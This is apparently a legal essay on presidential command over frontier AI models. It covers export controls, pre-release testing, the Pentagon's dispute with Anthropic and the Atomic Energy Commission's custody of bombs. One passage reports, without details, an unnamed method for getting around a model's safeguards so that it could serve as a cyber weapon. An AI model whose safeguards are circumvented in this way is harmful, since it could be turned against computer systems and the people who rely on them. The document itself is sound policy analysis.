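Executive-branch lawyers have read the commander-in-chief and foreign-affairs powers broadly. John Yoo, a law professor, argued in a 1996 article that the founders expected Presidents to be able to start wars without a declaration, and expected Congress to resist mainly by refusing to fund them. Yoo later joined the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Two weeks after the attacks of September 2001, he wrote an opinion there concluding that no statute could limit the President's decisions about how much force to use against terrorists, or when and how to use it.

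An August 2002 opinion from the same office applied this reasoning to interrogation. It argued that Congress could not use the law against torture to restrict questioning that the President had ordered as commander in chief. It did not mention *Youngstown*, the most obvious authority against it. Jack Goldsmith withdrew the opinion in 2004, when he headed the office.

Presidents of both parties have made claims like these, and Prakash collects examples in *Deciphering the Commander-in-Chief Clause* (2023). In 1996 President Clinton's lawyers objected to a bill that would have limited his ability to place American troops under United Nations commanders, saying that the President alone chooses who has tactical control over American forces. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations denied that Congress could restrict the transfer of prisoners from Guantánamo. In 1940 Jackson, as Roosevelt's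 Attorney General, had cited the commander-in-chief clause to get around limits on military aid to Britain. By 1952 he was complaining about government lawyers who invoked the title but could not say where its authority "begins or ends".

Prakash thinks the vagueness is deliberate, because a definition would set limits that a later President might regret. A State Department lawyer told a House committee in 1975 that a rigid and precise definition was almost impossible.

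Barron and Lederman (2008), in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, examined every case they could find since 1789 in which a President had claimed a war power that Congress could not restrict, as well as court opinions, major congressional debates and leading treatises. They found that Congress had interfered with the conduct of military campaigns throughout American history, sometimes second-guessing a President by statute in the middle of a war, and that until recently Presidents had generally accepted such laws as legitimate. Most scholars, including many critics of the Bush administration, had assumed that Congress must not interfere in this way. Some evidence from the founding suggests that Congress could even control troop movements.

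Barron and Lederman began their research in response to the opinions of 2001 and 2002. Barron, who had once worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, later recalled that its claims had struck him as problematic. That background is one reason for caution about their work, and another is that a President who complies with a statute may simply want to avoid a fight. They also say that history does not settle the constitutional question. But the present Supreme Court ought to respect this kind of evidence, because Congress has regulated the use of military force since the Washington administration, while the practice to which the *Slaughter* majority gave little weight dated only from 1887.

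Prakash reaches a similar conclusion from the meaning of the title. Eighteenth-century Britain had hundreds of commanders in chief, since the leader of any military unit could be one, and nearly all of them took orders from someone else. As commander in chief of the Continental Army, George Washington took orders from the Continental Congress, often very detailed ones. Prakash compares the title to "editor in chief", which means the principal editor, who may still take instructions from others. On this reading, the clause gives the President the powers of a top general and admiral, such as placing camps, directing patrols and repelling attacks, but not exclusive control over military operations, even in wartime. Early Presidents signed bills that regulated military operations in detail and then tried to carry out those laws.

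These findings help the case for insulating a weapon from the President, but neither account goes far enough to support it fully. Barron and Lederman exclude from Congress's power what they call superintendence, the President's position in charge of the armed forces. Georgetown Law's *Related Citations* summarises their study's companion article similarly: Congress has power over the commander in chief in all matters of war-making, except where a law would deprive the President of military superintendence.

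Prakash reads the commander-in-chief clause narrowly, but he finds much of the President's military authority elsewhere in Article II, in clauses that let the President appoint, direct and remove military officers. He argues that Congress may write detailed rules for an admiral, and may even create additional commanders in chief, but that the President remains the principal one.

The scholars most sceptical of presidential war powers therefore agree with Clinton's lawyers and Slaughter's that Congress cannot set up a military commander who does not answer to the President. They disagree widely about which orders Congress may forbid.

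The broader executive claims have more influence in practice than their legal support justifies, because courts seldom test them. A custodian who receives an urgent order will probably also receive an opinion from the President's lawyers that the order is lawful, and a court may not rule on the question for years, if ever.

### Command of a weapon that already exists

Congress can stop a weapon from existing. From 1993 to 2003, a statute barred the Energy Department from research that could lead to the production of a new low-yield nuclear weapon. Even Yoo's theory depends on Congress being free to refuse money. Congress can also restrict what an existing force does. Since 1878 it has been a crime to use the army to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or a statute allows it, even though the President undoubtedly commands those soldiers.

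Congress's power to withhold something doesn't always include the power to decide who controls it. Congress could refuse to build a weapon, but it doesn't follow that it may build one and let an independent board decide when to use it. Congress could abolish the FTC, but under *Slaughter* it may not keep the agency and protect its commissioners from removal by the President. Similarly, under *Zivotofsky*, Congress may withhold almost everything that makes recognition valuable but may not grant recognition itself.

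Congress once came close to giving an independent officer a place in the chain of command. After the Civil War, its Republican majority feared that President Andrew Johnson would use the army to obstruct the rebuilding of the South. In March 1867, Congress added a clause to the army's funding bill that required all military orders from the President or the Secretary of War to pass through the General of the Army, Ulysses Grant. The clause also barred Johnson from removing Grant or sending him away from Washington without the Senate's approval.

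Johnson signed the bill because the army needed the money, but protested that the clause took away part of his role as commander in chief. Congress repealed it in 1870, and no court ever ruled on it. The clause let Grant see every order and perhaps delay it, but not refuse it. Congress passed the Tenure of Office Act on the same day as the clause. That act required the Senate's consent before the President dismissed most senior officials, and in *Myers* the Supreme Court said it had been invalid. Giving a custodian removal protection and a veto would go further than the 1867 clause did, so the episode is a poor precedent for doing so.

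A 1940 statute was more modest and survived for a time. It prohibited the transfer of any naval weapon or ship unless the Chief of Naval Operations first certified that the country did not need it for its defence. Roosevelt wanted to give Britain 50 old destroyers in return for military bases. Jackson advised him to work within the statute rather than ignore it. He said that Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, could consider the value of the bases, and that Stark "may, and should" certify the ships if he judged that the exchange would strengthen the country's defences overall. Stark then certified the ships.

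Admiral Stark's certificate was a legal condition on what the President could do with an existing weapon, and the President's own lawyer treated it as binding. But Stark served under Roosevelt and would have found it hard to refuse after the Attorney General told him how to reach the answer the President wanted. Giving the decision to the President's subordinate probably made the law easier to defend, but it also made the law a weaker restraint on the President.

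These examples suggest that a custodian's position depends on how much Congress has decided in advance. Suppose a statute forbids anyone to use a weapon inside the United States without a judge's warrant, and the President orders the custodian to hand over the weapon without a warrant. A custodian who refuses is applying Congress's decision, and *Little* and *Hamdan* support the refusal. A rule that two officials must confirm that an order came from the President is also easy to defend, because it helps the President command. But a board that may refuse an order because it considers the President's target unwise is exercising its own military judgment, which is very hard to distinguish from command.

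Vague statutes fall in between. If Congress allows a weapon's use only when "necessary for the national defence", whoever has the final say on what is necessary has taken over much of the commander's job. A precise rule gives the custodian better legal cover, but Congress has to foresee the situation and may forbid something that turns out to be essential.

Even a precise rule may fail in an emergency. Prakash counts repelling attacks among the commander in chief's powers, and a President whose country was under attack would have the strongest case for ignoring a statute that withheld an effective defence. Defenders of the statute could reply that Congress might have declined to build the weapon, leaving the President without it. That reply is sound but limited, and few judges would want to rely on it during an attack.

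Congress's power over federal property doesn't solve the problem. Soldiers' rifles are federal property too, and if that power were enough, Congress could lock them all in a warehouse and let an independent board decide which wars they could be used in. The President would then command an army that could not shoot without the board's permission. Rules about storage, safety and record-keeping are a normal use of the property power, but a rule that gives the decision to fight to someone other than the President takes away the command that Jackson said Congress could not remove.

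All of this assumes that the weapon belongs to the armed forces or is already at their disposal. Truman's lawyers could show that the army needed steel, but the Supreme Court still held that his power as commander-in-chief did not let him seize the mills. A President who claimed command over a privately owned AI model would first have to show that the model, like a warship, was already at the armed forces' disposal.

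## When would those powers attach to a frontier AI system?

The President's military powers cover the armed forces and their equipment. A frontier model doesn't start out as military equipment, because a private company trains it and sells access to it to programmers, hospitals and other customers. The President's legal power over the model grows if the government becomes more involved with it. Most of that power comes from statutes, which Congress can amend. The President's constitutional powers matter most once soldiers or spies are using the model.

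| Government involvement | What the President can do | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|
| None | Restrict exports, enforce general laws | Statute |
| Help with security | Set terms for the help, decide who sees government secrets | Agreement with the company; the Constitution for secrets |
| Testing before release | Tell agencies what to test | Authority over the agencies, not the company |
| Military or intelligence use under contract | Command the forces that use the model, stop buying it | The Constitution for command; statute for buying |
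| Compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act | Put the government's orders first, and perhaps override the seller's terms | Statute |
| Government ownership, or a model built as a weapon | Command it, within rules that Congress makes | The Constitution and statute |

### A private model and the border

A company that has taken no help from the government and sold it nothing is in much the same position as the steel mills Truman seized. The President can enforce the laws that apply to it, such as those against computer crime. But Congress has not given Presidents a general power to switch a model off, and *Youngstown* suggests the Constitution doesn't either.

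Foreign trade is the exception. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

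The department relied on statute, not on the President's constitutional role in foreign affairs. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. The letter nevertheless applied to foreigners from every country.

Whether the statute reaches that far depends on what counts as an export. Model weights are the easy case. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But customers never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers, so a control on the weights would, as Rozenshtein points out, mainly affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. It would still give the government a say in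 who works on a model and who guards it.

He thinks some of a model's answers might also qualify, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack could count. But the letter restricted the models themselves, whatever customers asked.

The hardest claim to defend is that merely using a model is an export. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the Commerce Department said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology does not release it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay replies that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the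 deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law fell short.

A President can use the foreign-affairs power to negotiate with Britain about access to American models, but without a statute, that power probably doesn't extend to telling an American company which customers to serve. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and even in *Curtiss-Wright* the President had Congress's permission.

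The order was effective despite its legal weakness. Although the rule concerned foreigners, it cut off Americans' access to a product for 18 days, until the department withdrew it on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the department's reading of the law, but the withdrawal may make the case moot. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

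### Does guarding a model make it military?

President Trump's June memorandum offers willing companies security help that may resemble what defence contractors receive, according to the text published by the White House. A lawyer who wanted to extend presidential command could argue that the government guards the model because its theft would damage the country's defence, and that federal agencies may even have designed the security measures. The model would therefore have become part of the nation's defences, like a missile in a silo, and the commander in chief could decide how to use it.

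An obvious objection is that securing an AI system doesn't give the President control of it, just as guarding a factory doesn't give the President its products. A missile is military before anyone guards it, because the government buys it and assigns it to the air force. The Secret Service protects presidential candidates, but that protection doesn't oblige them to obey the President. Nor is importance to national defence enough. Truman argued that steel was essential to defence when he seized the mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court still ruled against him.

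The government's behaviour supports this reply. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a security clearance to support Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Yet when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the company to lift its limits on military use, he threatened to use a statute rather than claim that the commander in chief already controlled the model.

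The reply is right about the law, but it assumes that the company can still use its model, as a factory's owner can still open the door. If a government agency holds the keys that decrypt the weights, the company can't run the model without the agency. The agency can't run it either if the company owns the machines and the encrypted file, so the President has the practical power to stop the model but no right to use it.

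Control of secrets could give the President similar leverage. If the vault depends on classified technology, the President could use the power over clearances recognized in *Egan* to deny an engineer access to it, and a company with few qualified engineers might have to give in to the President's demands. The company could avoid this pressure by returning the technology, if it was willing to defend itself against foreign spies without the government's help.

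The custody board is part of the federal government but not of the armed forces, so transferring a private model's weights to it gives the President no military command over the model. But the board's members are federal officers, and after *Slaughter* the President can probably dismiss them. The transfer could therefore give the President power over the model's guards before the President has any claim to the model itself. The President wouldn't gain that power if the company kept the weights in its own vault.

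### Testing before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up the main system for examining models before their release. Several departments must develop classified tests of a model's ability to attack and defend computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The text in the Federal Register cites the Constitution and the laws in general as authority for the scheme, but no particular statute.

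That is enough authority for the President to instruct subordinates. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, and that once a model is on sale, the agency can test it like any other customer. But as *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out, an executive order can't create duties for private companies unless a statute already supports them. The paper adds that only the Defense Production Act would let the government force a company to hand over its model.

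Critics say that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the events that followed the order. The export letter to Anthropic came ten days later. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said that the government had requested this. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given a wider launch the "green light". The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations have early access and notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. The think tank, a firm opponent of the administration, imagines a President naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excluding the Democratic National Committee.

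In the government's defense, the order's text rules out mandatory licensing, and OpenAI agreed to a request; no official ordered it to wait. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks defended the export letter. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, so the government used export controls as a last resort. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Outsiders can't tell from these two accounts which side is right.

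People disagree less about whether a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. De Mooy considers review before release reasonable in principle. The Center for American Progress accepts that Congress may need to let Presidents restrict a model temporarily, with judges able to review the decision. A few days before the letter arrived, even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models. The critics mainly want a statute with published standards.

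"Licensing" describes the effect on OpenAI fairly well, but an informal system differs legally from a real licence. This favours the government in one respect, because a company has no formal refusal to challenge in court. But participation is voluntary, so a determined company could ignore a request and stay out without breaking the law, a gap that the Congressional Research Service has pointed out to Congress.

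Companies sometimes approach the government first. Anthropic briefed senior officials on an earlier Mythos model before anyone outside the company could use it. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on 5 December 2026, says that each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before the public and are withholding their methods.

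A briefing gives the President information and time, but no authority over the company. Outside the special rules for atomic energy, officials may generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so hearing about a company's discovery doesn't entitle them to classify it. The government can still use what it learns. If a company explains how to break a code, the President can direct intelligence agencies to use the method against foreign communications without the approval of the model's custodian.

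### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The President's constitutional powers apply to a frontier AI system when the military contracts to use it. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to versions built for national-security work, under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

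According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those bans because it couldn't see the Pentagon's questions to the model, alter a deployed copy or shut it down. The Pentagon and its contractors had custody of working copies, and only a contract limited their use. Anthropic might have sued if it had found out that the Pentagon had broken the contract.

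In February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline for accepting "all lawful uses". Shortly before it expired, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. He wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF", and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Amodei had said the day before that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, so both sides agreed about who commands the forces. They disagreed about whether a supplier interferes with command by selling only on certain conditions.

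It is hard to see how this could be interference when the supplier hasn't yet sold anything. A President whose forces can't buy a product on acceptable terms is in the same position as if Congress had never bought it. The government has a better argument once its forces depend on the product. The Pentagon official Emil Michael said that Anthropic had expected the department to call in real time for permission to depart from one of the bans. A disagreement also arose over the use of Claude in an overseas operation, after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about it. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but a commander could reasonably worry about having the same conversation in the middle of a battle.

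The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different statutes, and the company challenged each in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. One statute applies only when there is a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. She also found no legal basis for Hegseth's attempt to stop defence contractors from doing any business with the company. She accepted, as Anthropic did, that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

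A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with two of the three judges upholding Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In his view, the Pentagon acted because it considered a contract term essential and Anthropic refused it, not because of the company's opinions.

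The different wording of the statutes may explain part of the disagreement, but the judges also saw the government's motives differently. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

Neither court held that the President may take the model or make the company sell it. The only claim that directly tested the President's own authority was Anthropic's argument in California, citing *Youngstown*, that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected it because the company had made only passing references to the relevant statutes and hadn't shown that the President clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Her ruling reflects the weakness of Anthropic's argument more than the extent of presidential power,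 and it concerned orders to agencies, which a President normally has the right to give.

The administration has since tried to keep suppliers from regaining any control over military AI. In his June memorandum, Trump told security agencies that, as far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies. Agencies may make exceptions for up to a year.

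### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the President allocate scarce goods and require companies to fill government orders ahead of others. Trump and Joe Biden used it to increase medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Biden used it again during a shortage of baby formula.

How far the Defense Production Act reaches into an AI company depends on what the government demands, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. If the Pentagon wants more computing time on a model the company already sells, ahead of other customers, that is close to an ordinary priority order. If it wants the same model without the company's usage limits, it is asking for the product on terms the company has never offered. If it wants the company to retrain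 the model to stop refusing certain tasks, it is arguably ordering a new product, and the company could also argue that the government is dictating what the model may express.

One expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to compel it to make something it considered unsafe. Such a demand could still be lawful, but judges would have little precedent to guide them. The administration apparently dropped its threat to use the Act and chose the supply-chain label instead. Lin pointed out that the two are hard to reconcile, because using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label implied that it was a danger.

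The Act doesn't let the President seize a model outright. Its original power to requisition property expired in 1953, when Congress chose not to renew it, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Truman could have tried to use that power in the steel dispute, but his lawyers considered the procedure too slow. Some narrower seizure laws remain, including a 1948 provision about factories that refuse certain military orders, but nobody knows how a court would apply that provision to model weights.

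Congress keeps close control of the Act through its expiry dates. The Act lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 before Congress extended it until September 2026. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies can't issue new contracts with priority status during a lapse. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would renew the Act for five years but add conditions on the President's use of priority orders. Since the power to issue these orders ends unless Congress renews it, Congress can also restrict it.

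If the Act is available to the President, though, he or she could use it to get around a reluctant custodian. The custody board might refuse to open the vault for the attack on a foreign port, and the President might then send a priority order to the company that owns the model. The company couldn't comply without the board's keys. A court would have to decide which statute prevails, so Congress would be wise to settle the matter when it creates the board.

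### Control without ownership

When the government trains a model for the armed forces or buys one outright for them, the President commands it as he commands a warship, subject to any rules Congress makes. The June memorandum allows agencies to develop their own AI when commercial products are unsuitable, so such models may become more common.

Government ownership alone doesn't make a model a military asset. The government owns weather satellites, but the President doesn't direct them as commander in chief. If Congress passed a statute funding a model and assigning it to health officials for medical research, the President would supervise those officials, but they would still have to follow the statute. A President who wanted to move the model to the Pentagon would need authority from Congress or a strong constitutional argument.

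A government can gain much of an owner's control over a company without buying it, by using contracts, clearances, export licences and requests that are risky to refuse. People who write about AI policy call this soft nationalisation. It is hard to challenge because there may be no single act that takes anything from the company. Each official uses a power that is lawful, or at least arguably so, and the company agrees to the rest.

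If both Anthropic rulings stand, the government may not punish a company for criticising it, but may exclude the company for refusing a term that the Pentagon considers essential. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the industry group CCIA, argues that the appeals court has widened what counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors uncertain. The more a company depends on government business, the more it stands to lose by refusing, and smaller suppliers may give way long before a court hears their case.

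Soft nationalisation gives a President influence, but it doesn't turn statutory powers into constitutional ones. Congress could define supply-chain risk more narrowly, publish the rules for testing, or require a judge's approval before an export order shuts down a model at home. None of these laws would take away the President's command of the armed forces.

### Why a model is unlike a bomb

Much of the law on command developed around objects with an obvious military purpose, such as nuclear warheads. But the same AI model can help a doctor diagnose a patient, write accounting software and hack a power station. Lawyers call such technology dual-use, and export law has dealt with it for decades, usually by controlling a particular item, buyer or purpose.

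That approach is difficult to apply to a general model because nobody can remove the dangerous ability and ship the rest. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. Under Executive Order 14409, officials classify a model by its cyber capabilities, but the designation covers the whole model, including what it does for doctors. When Anthropic shut off Fable and Mythos in June, customers whose work had nothing to do with hacking lost access too. If cyber capability were enough to make a model a weapon under the President's command, the President would also gain power over a large part of civilian life. A general model is therefore more like steel than a bomb, and the President lost the steel case.

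Copies of the same model can have different legal positions. A company that gives the Pentagon a copy keeps the original, whereas the US Navy had 50 fewer destroyers after Roosevelt gave 50 to Britain. The President may command the forces using the Pentagon's copy while having no more power over the company's copy than over any other private property. A custodian therefore needs to ask which copy the President wants, who owns it and what it is for, rather than whether "the model" has become military. Once the custodian has released one copy, a veto over the original may have little effect.

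Finally, people can store, inspect and repair a bomb without setting it off, so one official can look after it while another decides whether to use it. A model does nothing while its weights sit on a disk, and people have to run it to learn what it can do. To test whether a model can break into a network, an agency has to let it try, and the test may give the agency a working method of attack. The companies that reported the cryptographic weaknesses had only been testing their models.

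Testing weakens the separation between authority to hold a model and authority to use it, which supporters of the custody board depend on, because if the board lets the NSA test the model for 30 days, it has already let the NSA use it. Executive Order 14409 calls for "appropriate" limits on what the government does with a model during testing. The board would need to agree on precise limits beforehand and keep a record of every test, because it can't take back what the testers have learned.

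## What happened when a civilian commission held the atomic bomb?

The United States has separated custody of a weapon from its use once before. At the start of 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian body, took custody of every American atomic bomb, while the air force kept the aircraft that would drop them. Presidents then ordered the bombs transferred to the armed forces in batches, as the law that created the commission allowed, and by 1967 the commission had no finished bombs left.

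### What the 1946 Act gave and kept back

Congress created the commission in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, after rejecting a bill that would have let serving military officers sit on its board and run its daily work. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) that supporters of civilian control feared a military programme would start an unthinking arms race and bypass democracy.

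The commissioners had nearly the same protection as members of the custody board. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent, and after a two-year start-up period they served staggered five-year terms. The President could remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", the same grounds that applied to the FTC's members until *Slaughter*.

The Act also made the commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country (the plutonium and enriched uranium used to make bombs) and of almost every plant that could produce a significant amount of it. It required the President to transfer all atomic weapons and their parts to the commission, and it made it a crime for anyone else to make or acquire such a weapon without the commission's authority.

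But section 6 let the President direct the commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces for whatever use he considered necessary for national defence. The section didn't require an emergency, a judge's approval or the commission's agreement. The commission also needed the President's consent, given at least once a year, to manufacture bombs. If the military objected to something the commission did, the army or navy secretary could take the dispute to the President, "whose decision shall be final".

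Removal protection therefore made little difference to who got the bombs. A commissioner who thought a delivery unwise could object and keep the job, but the commission still had to deliver. Refusing would have violated the statute, and might well have counted as neglect of duty or malfeasance. The custody board has the power to refuse, which the commission never had.

Section 6 also suggests that the commission does not contradict the FTC lawyers' claim in *Slaughter* that Congress had never given a preclusive power to a multimember agency. The commission only built and stored the bombs, and the President still decided whether to arm the military with them.

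### The meeting of 21 July 1948

In April 1947 the commissioners told President Truman that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no teams competent to assemble them. Military officers nevertheless soon asked for custody. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, replied that the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain.

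*History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once-secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), reproduces the military's case from late spring 1948. General Kenneth Nichols drafted a memorandum calling for a chain of command that ran "straight and clean" from the Commander-in-Chief to the units that would fight. He warned that if two authorities controlled one function, people might fail to act simply because they were confused. Hamilton had made much the same argument for a single executive.

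In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States with the commission. On 21 July the Defense Secretary, James Forrestal, went to the White House with the secretaries of the army and the air force to ask for all the atomic bombs. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, also came, with his four colleagues.

*Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), a short record of the meeting, gives the military's two main reasons for wanting custody: that whoever would have to deliver the bomb should hold it and so become familiar with it, and that authority should be concentrated under a unified command. Lilienthal objected that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because it had the widest international and diplomatic consequences. He also said that the 1946 Act dealt with the President's own constitutional position, and that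 the commission could inspect and improve the bombs more efficiently if it kept them. Truman answered that he was responsible for using the bomb and proposed to keep that responsibility.

Lilienthal's diary, which Wellerstein (2025) draws on in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, records that the air force secretary, Stuart Symington, compared the bomb to goods that improve once salesmen hear customers' complaints. Truman replied, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." He said it killed women, children and unarmed people, so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon.

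Two days later Truman turned the request down. In public he called custody of the bombs a "proper function of the civil authorities". Wainstein's declassified study, *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, cites Forrestal's diary, which records that Truman attributed the decision to the coming election and said he might reconsider it afterwards. A week before the meeting, Truman had also told Forrestal that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. His budget director thought the armed services too jealous and insubordinate to have custody.

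Both diarists had a stake in the dispute, Lilienthal as the winner and Forrestal as the loser. But both say Truman was guarding his own authority, and the record of the meeting supports them. The commission was useful to him because it kept his generals from controlling the bomb. Lilienthal won by persuading Truman, who could have ordered the commission to hand over the bomb that afternoon.

### How the commission lost the bombs

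The armed forces began by doing the commission's work. By 1950 they had about 1,500 trained people inspecting and maintaining bombs under the commission's supervision. At one storage site the commission had 11 employees and the military had about 500 people. Bradbury's argument that soldiers couldn't look after the weapons was now weak.

The design of the early bombs also made it easy to hand them over in stages. The nuclear material sat in a removable capsule, without which the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion. On 14 June 1950 Truman gave the military 90 non-nuclear assemblies for training. After the Korean War began later that month, he let the military store others abroad, and 89 were in Britain by the end of July. The capsules stayed with the commission in the United States, ready to follow by fast aircraft.

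In the spring of 1951 Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, somehow found out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked Truman for complete atomic bombs. He called the White House, but when Truman saw him on 6 April, the President had already decided to approve the transfer. Nine bombs went to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, as the President's personal representative, and reached Guam that summer. Dean had believed that the President would hear the commission before deciding such a request, but section 6 did not require this.

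On 10 September 1952 Truman approved a general rule giving the Defense Department custody of all atomic weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as "operational flexibility and military readiness" might require. The commission would keep the rest. The rule set no upper limit on the military's share, so the military could justify a larger one whenever its plans required it.

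Wainstein's figures show what happened next:

| Year | Weapons held by the commission | Weapons held by the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 429 | 9 |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 |

According to Wellerstein, Dwight Eisenhower inherited about 1,000 bombs in January 1953, with all but a few dozen in civilian hands. When he left office in 1961, there were some 18,000, with 90% under military control. The counts don't match exactly, partly because agencies kept records differently. The commission's stock more than tripled between 1953 and 1959, but its share of the total fell sharply because the armed forces received most of the new weapons.

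Some of the commission's remaining custody was a formality. In 1955 Eisenhower let the military station its most powerful bombs, those above 600 kilotons, at bases and on ships, but required them to stay in the commission's custody. The commission first sent civilians to accompany them. The Pentagon complained that a civilian's presence aboard a warship, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. From 1956 the commission instead appointed the ships' captains and base commanders as its custodians, though they still took their orders from the military.

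Speed was the usual argument for each concession. In 1953 the commission estimated that an order to release the bombs would reach the storage sites 12 minutes after the President gave it. Roger Kyes, the Deputy Defense Secretary, thought this assumed ideal conditions, and a practice alert in June 1955 revealed potentially serious delays. In April 1956 Eisenhower approved a procedure under which all finished bombs would pass to the military automatically in a defence emergency. Certain senior commanders could declare such an emergency without first asking him to approve the transfer. Truman had kept the bombs from the generals so that he could decide. Eisenhower's procedure weakened the President's control of them as well as the commission's. Four years later a revised agreement gave the Joint Chiefs or higher authority the decision to transfer the remaining bombs.

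The commission resisted openly once. Four days before leaving office in January 1961, Eisenhower ordered another large transfer of bombs to the Defense Department. On 7 February the acting chairman told the new President, John F. Kennedy, that the commission would delay the transfer so that he could review it. The commissioners worried about sending more weapons abroad and about losing civilian control. Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Defense Secretary, disagreed that moving bombs to his department eroded civilian control.

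Kennedy approved the transfer in May, except for weapons meant to support allied forces, and asked for a "substantial reserve" to remain in the national storage sites. The commission released a first batch and held back the rest pending a definition of "substantial," but Kennedy's administration soon ordered it to proceed. The commission had gained a few months and a second look by a new President, but it had not defied a President who had considered the matter and insisted.

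By 1966 the commission expected to keep only about 1,800 weapons, roughly 6% of the stockpile, all at military sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving up custody of them, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

The commissioners' protection from removal lasted longer than the commission's custody of the bomb. When Congress replaced the commission in 1974, it repeated the old removal clause almost word for word in *42 USC 5841*, the statute for the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which does not hold nuclear weapons.
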